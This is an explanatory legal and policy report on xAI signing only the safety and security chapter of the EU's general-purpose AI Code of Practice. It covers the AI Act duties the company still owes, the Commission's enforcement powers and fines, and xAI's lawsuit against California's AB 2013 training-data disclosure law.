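# xAI's signing of only the safety and security chapter of the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

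## The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and the Code's three chapters

On 31 July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, said it would sign one of the three chapters of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, the one on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it has to show the European Commission by other means that it meets the law on those two subjects. (xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and some of its later filings name it SpacexAI LLC. It is "xAI" throughout what follows.)

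The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. Its duties for general-purpose AI models apply to every company that puts one on the European market, whether or not the company has signed the Code of Practice ("the Code"). The Code is a separate, voluntary document that offers a recognised way to show that a company meets those duties. xAI still has all the same duties, but it cannot rely on the two chapters it left unsigned to show that it meets them.

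### Who counts as a provider

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Because this definition is hard to apply to a particular model, the Commission published guidelines with a rule of thumb on 18 July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps a computer carries out) and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* equates this amount of computation with a model of about one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. Grok-1, xAI's first model, had 314 billion parameters. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a system that only transcribes speech or forecasts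 the weather does not count, even if its training exceeds the threshold. A smaller model can still count if it has broad abilities.

The duties apply to the "provider", meaning whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or paid. They apply even if a company offers the model only inside its own app, because, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a developer that builds its model into its own AI system and offers that system in the EU has placed the model on the market. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so xAI remains the sole provider for most businesses that build on Grok.

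A provider based outside the EU, such as xAI, must also appoint an authorised representative inside it. This is more than a postal address. Under Article 54, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the representative has to verify that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and fulfilled its other duties. It keeps a copy of that documentation for ten years. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models.)

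### When a model carries systemic risk

A second, heavier set of duties applies to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk here means a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale through the products built on a model, and significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

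Because nobody can directly measure whether a model has "high impact capabilities", the Act uses training compute as a proxy. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model. The total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and can change the threshold as the technology changes.

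The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it. It may argue in the same notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones, for instance by citing benchmark results, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The heavier duties apply in the meantime, so contesting the classification does not delay them.

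### What the law requires

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, sets four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- Under point (a), it must write technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it current, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Under point (b), it must give developers who want to build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
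- Under point (c), it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular it must identify and respect rights reservations, the statements (often machine-readable) by which rightsholders forbid copying of their works for text and data mining.
- Under point (d), it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

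Only the duties to have a copyright policy and a training-content summary apply to every provider. Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

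These provisions are short, and companies cannot tell from phrases such as "sufficiently detailed", "state of the art" and "adequate" what would satisfy the regulator. The Code is meant to clarify this.

### The Code and its chapters

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they published a first draft on 14 November 2024. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the final version came out on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began to apply. More than 1,000 stakeholders gave input, including model providers, academics and rightsholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

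Of the thirteen people credited on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), nine, including Samwald and Bengio, are named on the safety and security chapter and two on the transparency chapter. The safety and security chapter contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments, and the other two chapters have one each. xAI therefore signed most of the Code's commitments, but the chapter it signed concerns only a handful of companies, and it declined the two chapters written for every provider.

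The chapters correspond to the Act's duties as follows.

| Duty | Provision of the AI Act | Chapter of the Code | Did xAI sign it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Article 53(1)(a) | Transparency | No |
| Extra documentation for models with systemic risk | Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI, Section 2 | Safety and security | Yes |
| Information for downstream developers | Article 53(1)(b) | Transparency | No |
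| Copyright policy | Article 53(1)(c) | Copyright | No |
| Training-content summary | Article 53(1)(d) | None: a separate mandatory template | Not applicable |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Article 55(1) | Safety and security | Yes |

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, July 2025) divides the documentation duty between two chapters. The transparency chapter covers the documentation that all providers owe, and the safety and security chapter covers the additional items for models with systemic risk. xAI has therefore committed itself to part of the Act's documentation duty even without signing the transparency chapter.

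The AI Act itself requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the AI Office issued on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code. The Code does not cover this summary, so the duty applies regardless of which chapters a provider signs, if any. xAI's partial signature therefore does not affect its obligation to publish one.

### What the Code is worth in law

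On 1 August 2025, the day after xAI's announcement, the Commission published its opinion that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports one reservation about the Code's lack of formal key performance indicators, though the Commission judged its reporting commitments good enough for now. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also found the Code adequate in a separate assessment. These findings give a signature most of its practical value, because Article 53(4) lets providers rely on an approved code and requires everyone else to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

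All three chapters open with the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The recitals of the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised European standard can give (Council of the EU, 2026). The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the Union. Before that, a company that stayed out of a chapter had some reason to fear that the Commission might later extend it to non-signatories.

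The Act does not obviously provide for signing only the safety and security chapter, as xAI did. *Article 56* lets providers whose models do not present systemic risk limit their adherence to the Article 53 duties, which in practice means signing the transparency and copyright chapters and leaving out safety and security. The European Commission still accepted xAI's signature. By September 2026, its page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a separate sentence below the list named xAI as the only company that had signed a single chapter.

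### The timetable, and where Grok falls on it

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, require access to models and impose fines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission does not insist that they retrain these older models where that is technically or economically infeasible, as long as they explain why in their documentation. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as safety components in products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

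Grok 3 (February 2025) and Grok 4 (9 July 2025) came out before the August 2025 cutoff, so xAI has until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Grok 4 Fast (September 2025), Grok 4.1 (November 2025) and everything since seem to have had to comply from the day of release. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as running from the start of pre-training, the long first phase of training on bulk data, through all later development. xAI could therefore argue that a release that reuses Grok 4's pre-training is still Grok 4 and keeps the later deadline. That argument would work for an update but not for a new model pre-trained from scratch.

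xAI's signature does not prove that these models carry systemic risk. The safety and security chapter is written for providers of models with systemic risk, but the European Commission's guidance on signing also allows providers that neither have nor plan such models to sign it.

Compute is better evidence. xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, which had roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in its first phase. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated peak, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and passes 10^25 operations in about 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. Training runs for models of this class last weeks or months, so the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of five. Official confirmation would have to come from xAI's notification to the AI Office, which is confidential,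 or from the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish. It is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, that Grok 3 and the flagship models after it count as models with systemic risk. If they do, the duties in Article 55 would bind xAI even if it had signed nothing.

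## What xAI announced in July 2025 and the reasons it gave

Providers that already had a general-purpose model on the EU market needed to sign the Code before 1 August, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Others could join later. Grok was already on the market, so xAI had about three weeks after the Code's publication to decide. It announced its decision on the last day.

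### From Meta's refusal to the Commission's list

By the end of July, Meta had refused to sign any part of the Code. Anthropic had announced on 21 July that it intended to sign. OpenAI had said it planned to sign, as The Decoder noted in *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said his company probably would. On 30 July, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced in a blog post that Google would sign too.

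xAI followed on Thursday 31 July with a short post on X, the social network it owns. Stieffatre, in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, set the two companies' decisions side by side and took xAI to mean that it would sign the safety part and nothing else. xAI had not quite written that. It had written that it would sign one chapter, and had criticised the rest. When Reuters asked, outside regular business hours, whether it planned to sign the other two chapters, the company did not respond.

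The Commission published its first list of signatories on Friday 1 August, with 26 companies including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It dealt with xAI separately, explaining that the company had signed only the safety and security chapter and would have to show by other means that it met the Act's transparency and copyright obligations. Those obligations began to apply on 2 August.

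The European Commission's page still had nearly the same sentence about xAI in September 2026. The sentence uses the Act's phrase "alternative adequate means" and contains no criticism of the company. In thirteen months, xAI had not signed another chapter, and Meta was still absent from the list.

### The wording of xAI's post

In the two-sentence post, xAI wrote that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the chapter on safety and security. It acknowledged that the AI Act and the Code "have a portion that promotes AI safety", but objected that "its other parts contain requirements that are profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

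xAI was criticising the Act and the Code together, and the wording leaves open which of them it mainly had in mind ("its" is singular but follows two nouns). This matters for understanding the decision, because a company can decline a chapter of the Code but cannot decline the Act. Suppose xAI thought that the Code's copyright chapter demands more than the Act does. Then refusing the chapter was a sensible remedy, since xAI would owe only what the Act itself requires. If instead it objected to the Act's own copyright rule, refusing the chapter gained it very little: it still has to have a copyright policy and respect rights reservations. "Over-reach" fits the first reading somewhat better, because the word suggests that the drafters went past a limit. But that is a lot to rest on one word.

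xAI's complaint about innovation is even vaguer. xAI named no measure and did not mention the transparency chapter, whose main tool is a model documentation form that the European Commission describes as user-friendly. xAI did not explain how filling in such a form would do profound harm to innovation. It may have had something else in mind, such as the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, which no chapter of the Code covers.

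xAI also did not say how it would meet the duties covered by the two chapters it did not sign. The Commission's entry the next day names the legal route but describes no document or policy that xAI had offered in place of those chapters.

xAI gave two reasons in its post, damage to innovation and over-reach on copyright. It may also have wanted to protect trade secrets, avoid giving copyright owners material for lawsuits, or avoid paperwork, but these motives do not appear in the post and are inferred from what the company has done elsewhere.

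### Google and Meta had similar complaints

Google's objections were more specific than xAI's. In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Walker warned of "departures from EU copyright law", steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Google still committed to all three chapters and promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate. Meta said that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act, which is close to what xAI meant by over-reach if it was talking about the Code. Meta signed none of the chapters and declared that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". The three companies had overlapping complaints but made different choices, so xAI's complaints cannot fully explain its choice. Each company also had to judge how much it valued the legal certainty that comes with signing,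 which xAI's post does not discuss.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data in California

xAI has argued against disclosing training data at far greater length in an American court. On 29 December 2025, five months after the post, it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over a state law called Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). The case is *xAI v. Bonta*.

AB 2013 requires developers who offer a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets and the number of data points in them, which can be a general range. They must also disclose whether the data include copyrighted material or personal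 information, whether they bought or licensed the datasets, when they collected them, and whether they used synthetic data. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022.

It does not require a searchable list of individual works, as Popular AI explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). It also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

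xAI's complaint runs to 55 pages and rests on three parts of the US Constitution. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* sets out the arguments in detail.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Developers compete to find good data that their rivals lack. xAI reasons that if OpenAI learned that xAI had trained on an important dataset that OpenAI did not have, OpenAI would almost certainly get it and xAI would lose its advantage, so publication would destroy the property.

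The law also requires the owner of a trade secret to make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. xAI therefore said that it binds all employees with confidentiality clauses, discloses storage locations only to those who need them, uses automatic alerts for when someone opens or moves certain datasets, and limits access by role.

xAI also argued that the requirement was unfair. It began collecting data in March and April 2023, and California's legislators did not introduce the bill until January 2024, so the company says it had no warning that it might have to publish such details. This argument is stronger for the early models than for the later ones. Grok 3 and Grok 4 came out in 2025, after the governor signed the bill in September 2024, and xAI could hardly claim surprise about data it acquired for them after that date.

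The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech from people and companies. xAI argues that California is forcing it to describe how it builds Grok, and that the state discriminates by exempting favoured uses (security, aircraft operation and national defence). It also suspects that California is targeting the data for a political purpose, to indirectly influence the views Grok expresses.

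xAI doubts that consumers would gain anything in return. Someone choosing an AI model for driving directions, it argues, has no way of knowing whether one trained on ten thousand road maps is better than one trained on a thousand. It would rather publish tests of how its models behave, such as the political-bias results in its "model cards" (short public documents about each model).

The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", or specify how detailed a high-level summary must be. xAI says it cannot tell whether it may list "the Internet" as a source or must name the Library of Congress.

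### What the lawsuit can explain about July 2025

The complaint makes trade secrecy a plausible motive for xAI's decision on the Code. By xAI's own account, it had been guarding the details of its datasets since 2023, so its concern predated the Code. However, xAI's lawyers wrote the complaint to win a case under the US Constitution, so they had good reason to stress how much secrecy matters to the company. xAI's July 2025 post does not mention trade secrets, though Google had raised them publicly the day before.

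In California, xAI is fighting a requirement to publish information about its training data. In the EU, that duty comes from the training-content summary, which every provider owes whether or not it signs the code. The documentation in the transparency chapter goes only to authorities on request and to developers who build on the model. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, makes a similar distinction among American laws. Some rely on disclosure to regulators or let companies black out trade secrets, as California's SB 53, a safety law for advanced AI, does. Sokhansanj thinks such provisions weaken a takings claim. Refusing the transparency chapter therefore did not free xAI from the kind of disclosure it objects to in California. xAI may dislike giving such details even to a regulator in confidence, but the California case is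 poor evidence of that.

The lawsuit is even less informative about copyright. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether a dataset contains protected works, but it does not require them to respect rights reservations, which are central to the European copyright duty. A company could therefore have little objection to the California rule and still strongly oppose the European one.

xAI's other litigation suggests that its objections to AI regulation are wider than training data. On 9 April 2026 it sued to stop Colorado from enforcing that state's AI Act, according to Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*. This fits the broad complaint about innovation in the 2025 post rather better than it fits any particular grievance about the Code's documentation form.

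xAI did publish something under AB 2013. On 30 December 2025, the day after it sued, it posted a limited disclosure which, it maintains, reveals no trade secrets. Evidently the company believes that it can describe its data in general terms without giving away anything valuable, and its fear is that the state will demand more.

### The district court refuses to block the law

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

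Bernal did accept that xAI had the right to sue, because it faced a credible threat of enforcement. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the threat arose because the company had complied only in part and clearly did not want to disclose more, while the state would not promise to refrain from enforcing the law against it.

The takings claim failed for lack of detail. Bernal agreed that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had described the AI industry in general instead of its own data. It conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It did not allege that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than competitors' datasets, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes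 Bernal on xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

This also weakens the trade-secret explanation of the 2025 decision, but does not refute it. xAI had strong reasons to show the judge what it stood to lose, yet it offered only hypotheticals. It may have feared that a precise description would reveal the secret, but courts routinely keep such material confidential, and xAI cited orders in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity that allowed only lawyers to see training data. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their own AB 2013 disclosures without suing. Sokhansanj points out that if California accepts those fairly general documents, xAI will need to show why the same level of detail would hurt it more than it hurts OpenAI and Anthropic.

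The compelled speech claim came closer to succeeding. American courts apply tests of different strictness to laws of this kind, and much of the dispute is about which test to use.

| Test | What it requires | Who favours it in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The state has a compelling interest, and the law fits it tightly | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny (the *Central Hudson* test) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
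| Rational-basis review (the *Zauderer* test) | The disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | California, on appeal |

Bernal first decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. He reasoned that people choosing an AI model can use a summary of its training data to judge whether it suits their purpose. Someone with medical questions, for example, might want to know whether the developer trained the model on medical data. xAI had cited words about biased data as evidence of a political purpose, but they came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and Bernal found nothing in the statute itself to suggest that California wanted to influence what models say.

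He was tempted by the most lenient test but chose the intermediate one, because the Supreme Court has rarely used the lenient test outside cases about misleading advertising. Under the intermediate test, he thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He was less sure that the law goes no further than it needs to, and wanted more evidence. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, but an injunction requires more than that.

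On vagueness, Bernal noted that the statute follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list, and that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent trouble. He left open whether later evidence might change his mind.

### The appeal

xAI took the refusal to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. In its brief of May 2026 it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). It kept all three grounds and again asked for strict scrutiny. California answered in July that AB 2013 concerns "classic commercial speech", a phrase that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes, and that xAI had still not identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish. In September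 xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

If the judges apply strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and find that AB 2013 fails it, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. That would include SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require AI developers to disclose safety information. A win on property or vagueness grounds would probably do less damage to other laws.

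Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, told Transformer that one could plausibly conclude "xAI doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period". His organisation filed a brief against xAI, so this is an opponent's reading. The European decision is also some evidence against it, since the chapter xAI signed commits it to reporting on its models to the AI Office. But xAI signed voluntarily, and a company can consistently volunteer information while denying that a government may compel it.

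The Ninth Circuit heard oral argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest pressed California's lawyer on where the state's power to demand information would end, a natural question about a law with an open-ended list of twelve topics. The judges are deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. The constitutional claims remain with Judge Bernal, who has paused the case until the appeal is over. As of 28 November, the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision, according to Popular AI, and xAI still had to comply with AB 2013.

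## What signing one chapter changes in law and enforcement

Two provisions of the AI Act let providers either follow an approved code or prove compliance by other adequate means. Article 53(4) covers documentation and copyright, and Article 55(2) covers the safety duties for models with systemic risk. Neither lists what the other means might be. Because the provisions are separate, a company can use the Code for one set of duties and its own evidence for the other, which is roughly what xAI has chosen.

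### Full, partial and no signature

A full signatory gets simpler supervision. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement on whether such companies adhere to the Code. For example, to judge whether Google protects its models well enough against theft, the AI Office can check whether Google has taken the security measures in the Code, without first having to work out what "adequate" cybersecurity means for Google's particular systems. The Commission also promises signatories "increased trust", a vaguer benefit.

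A signature alone does not earn these benefits. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) treats a signature as a signal that the provider intends to adhere to the code. The provider shows compliance by carrying out the measures.

A company that signs none of the code, such as Meta, must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. At any point in a model's life, it may also receive more requests for information, and more requests for access so that the Commission can evaluate its models. The Commission says this is because the AI Office will know less about how such a company complies and so "will typically need more detailed information", including about changes to models.

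xAI is in between. In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission explains that a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of easier proof "in that respect". So the loss goes chapter by chapter: xAI keeps the easier route for safety and security and loses it for documentation and copyright.

It is less clear how many extra questions xAI should expect. The Commission's warning about more frequent requests applies to providers that "do not adhere" to the Code and does not mention partial signatories. Applied consistently, it would mean more questions for xAI about documentation and copyright but not about safety. But these subjects overlap. If xAI changes a Grok model after release, the AI Office could want the details both to check the documentation and to judge the risks.

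Signing the safety chapter may also have added less to xAI's burden than it seems. The Commission expects all providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively, even those that don't use the Code. If xAI had refused the chapter, it would still have been expected to report, but without an agreed format.

### Why adherence is not immunity

The Commission's promise is about where it will focus, but nothing in the Act stops it from investigating a full signatory as thoroughly as it likes. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

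The Code gives no presumption of conformity, so adherence is only evidence that the Commission weighs with everything else. A harmonised standard would give that presumption, and the Commission would have to overcome it before finding a breach. The Code is a stopgap until such standards exist.

Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists only four grounds for a fine: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model. If xAI neglected a commitment in the safety chapter, the Commission would still have to show that xAI had breached Article 55 or some other provision. But xAI could no longer point to the Code as proof of compliance, and would have to argue that whatever it did instead was good enough.

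### How a gap analysis works

The Commission says a provider outside the Code could, for example, explain its compliance through a gap analysis that compares its own measures with the Code's and accounts for the differences.

For the transparency chapter, a provider could go through the Code's Model Documentation Form item by item and note where it already keeps the same information. If it records something different or nothing at all, it then either fills the gap or argues that it meets the Act's requirement anyway. For example, energy consumption belongs in the technical documentation. A provider that measured electricity use only for a whole data centre would have to explain in its gap analysis how it used that figure to estimate one model's consumption.

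The legal test is still whether a provider complies with the Act, not the Code. If a measure in the Code demands more than the Act does, a provider may leave it out and explain why. A gap analysis would therefore be a good place for xAI to develop its complaint about copyright "over-reach". xAI would have to name the measure it objects to and show that Article 53(1)(c) does not require it, and it did neither in its post.

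Still, the method makes the Code the reference point even for companies that rejected it. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, a firm that acts as EU representative for AI providers, and so has seen this supervision firsthand. If the phrase reflects the Office's own view, companies have less room for a substantially different approach than Article 53(4) suggests. But it is one lawyer's wording, and the Act requires companies to comply with its articles, not the Code's chapters.

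The Commission introduces this method with "for instance", so a provider does not have to use it, and another form of explanation might be acceptable. In any form, xAI must give the explanation to the AI Office, not to the public, and the Commission must protect any trade secrets in it. If xAI declined the transparency chapter partly for secrecy, the decision may have been somewhat counterproductive, since the AI Office is likely to want more detail from a company that does not use the standard form.

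### xAI's position, duty by duty

| Duty | Does xAI's signature cover it? | What xAI can offer as proof |
|---|---|---|
| General technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | No | The documentation itself, with an explanation such as a gap analysis against the transparency chapter |
| Extra documentation for models with systemic risk, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | Adherence to the safety and security chapter |
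| Information for downstream developers, Article 53(1)(b) | No | The information it gives them, with an explanation of why it is enough |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | No | Its own policy, with an explanation such as a gap analysis against the copyright chapter |
| Training-content summary, Article 53(1)(d) | No, and no chapter does | The published summary on the official template |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, Article 55(1) | Yes | Adherence to the safety and security chapter |
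| Notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, Article 52 | No, and no chapter does | The notification |
| Authorised representative in the EU, Article 54 | No, and no chapter does | The written mandate |

xAI is in the same position as a full signatory on the training-content summary, the notification and the representative. Its partial signature affects only three of the eight duties: general documentation, information for downstream developers, and the copyright policy.

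### Leniency, withdrawal and the Signatory Taskforce

The Commission said the AI Office would at first assume good faith and work with signatories that did not carry out every commitment immediately, because they had little time to make changes such as rebuilding their cybersecurity.

The AI Office's offer of patience does not distinguish between full and partial signatories. On its natural reading, it covered xAI's commitments under the safety and security chapter. It could not cover documentation or copyright, where xAI had made no commitments. For those duties, xAI had only the option the Commission gave every provider that expected difficulties, which was to tell the AI Office how and when it would comply.

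The difference was probably small, since the European Commission could not fine any provider during that first year. The Commission also said it would fully enforce all the obligations once its powers began.

A signatory may withdraw at any time. If xAI withdrew from the safety and security chapter, it would have to prove compliance with Article 55 in its own way. xAI can still sign the other two chapters, since there is no final deadline. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by about July 2027. The office will invite signatories to sign any updated version, so xAI would have to decide again whether to sign.

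Signatories can also join a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The Office announced it on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Members discuss how to apply the commitments and can comment on draft guidance. Joining would give xAI some influence over how the AI Office interprets the safety chapter, and perhaps over how it interprets the two chapters xAI declined to sign.

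xAI's membership is unconfirmed. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories have joined, which means that some have not. The list of members is in the Vademecum, the Taskforce's rulebook. On its main page about the Code, the European Commission names no members.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers apply to signatories and non-signatories alike.

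The Commission's mildest enforcement power is the request for information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it may ask a company for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request is sent. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete. The AI Office could ask xAI for the documentation it would have drawn up on the Code's form if it had signed the transparency chapter.

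The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules, which let it ask for access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do. The experts must keep what they learn confidential. To judge their independence, the Commission looks at their contracts with the company over at least the previous twelve months.

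Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request corrective measures. It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The wording does not limit withdrawal to safety problems, but the Commission would find it hard to defend requesting Grok's withdrawal over incomplete paperwork.

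Under Article 93, a provider can end a case about systemic risk by offering commitments to reduce that risk, which the Commission then makes binding. xAI could therefore settle a safety case this way, but the Article offers no equivalent for disputes about copyright or ordinary documentation, which are covered by the chapters xAI did not sign.

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings, and in urgent cases it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on prima facie evidence of an infringement. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. If the breach continues, the five years start when it ends. Each request for information restarts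 the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases.

These rules also affect trade secrets, which have been central to xAI's lawsuit in California. In formal proceedings, the Commission can ask a company to identify its business secrets and justify each claim. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. xAI would therefore risk losing confidential treatment if it relied on general assertions of secrecy, which failed to persuade the California judge.

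A case can also start with a complaint. On 31 July 2026, the European Commission opened a complaints channel for businesses that build AI systems on someone else's model (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). A company that builds on Grok and does not get the information it needs can complain there, regardless of which chapters xAI has signed.

### How large a fine could be

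The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for providers with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover. At a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

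The maximum fine for xAI depends heavily on whose turnover counts. If, for illustration, xAI had a turnover of €2 billion and the whole SpaceX group had €20 billion, the maximum would be ten times higher based on the group's turnover.

Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* inserts the Act's definition of a provider, which covers a single person or body, not a corporate group. Read literally, that points to the company that offers Grok. Article 99, which sets fines for other kinds of infringement, supports this reading because it uses a word that Article 101 does not, "undertaking", which in EU competition law can include a parent company and its subsidiaries.

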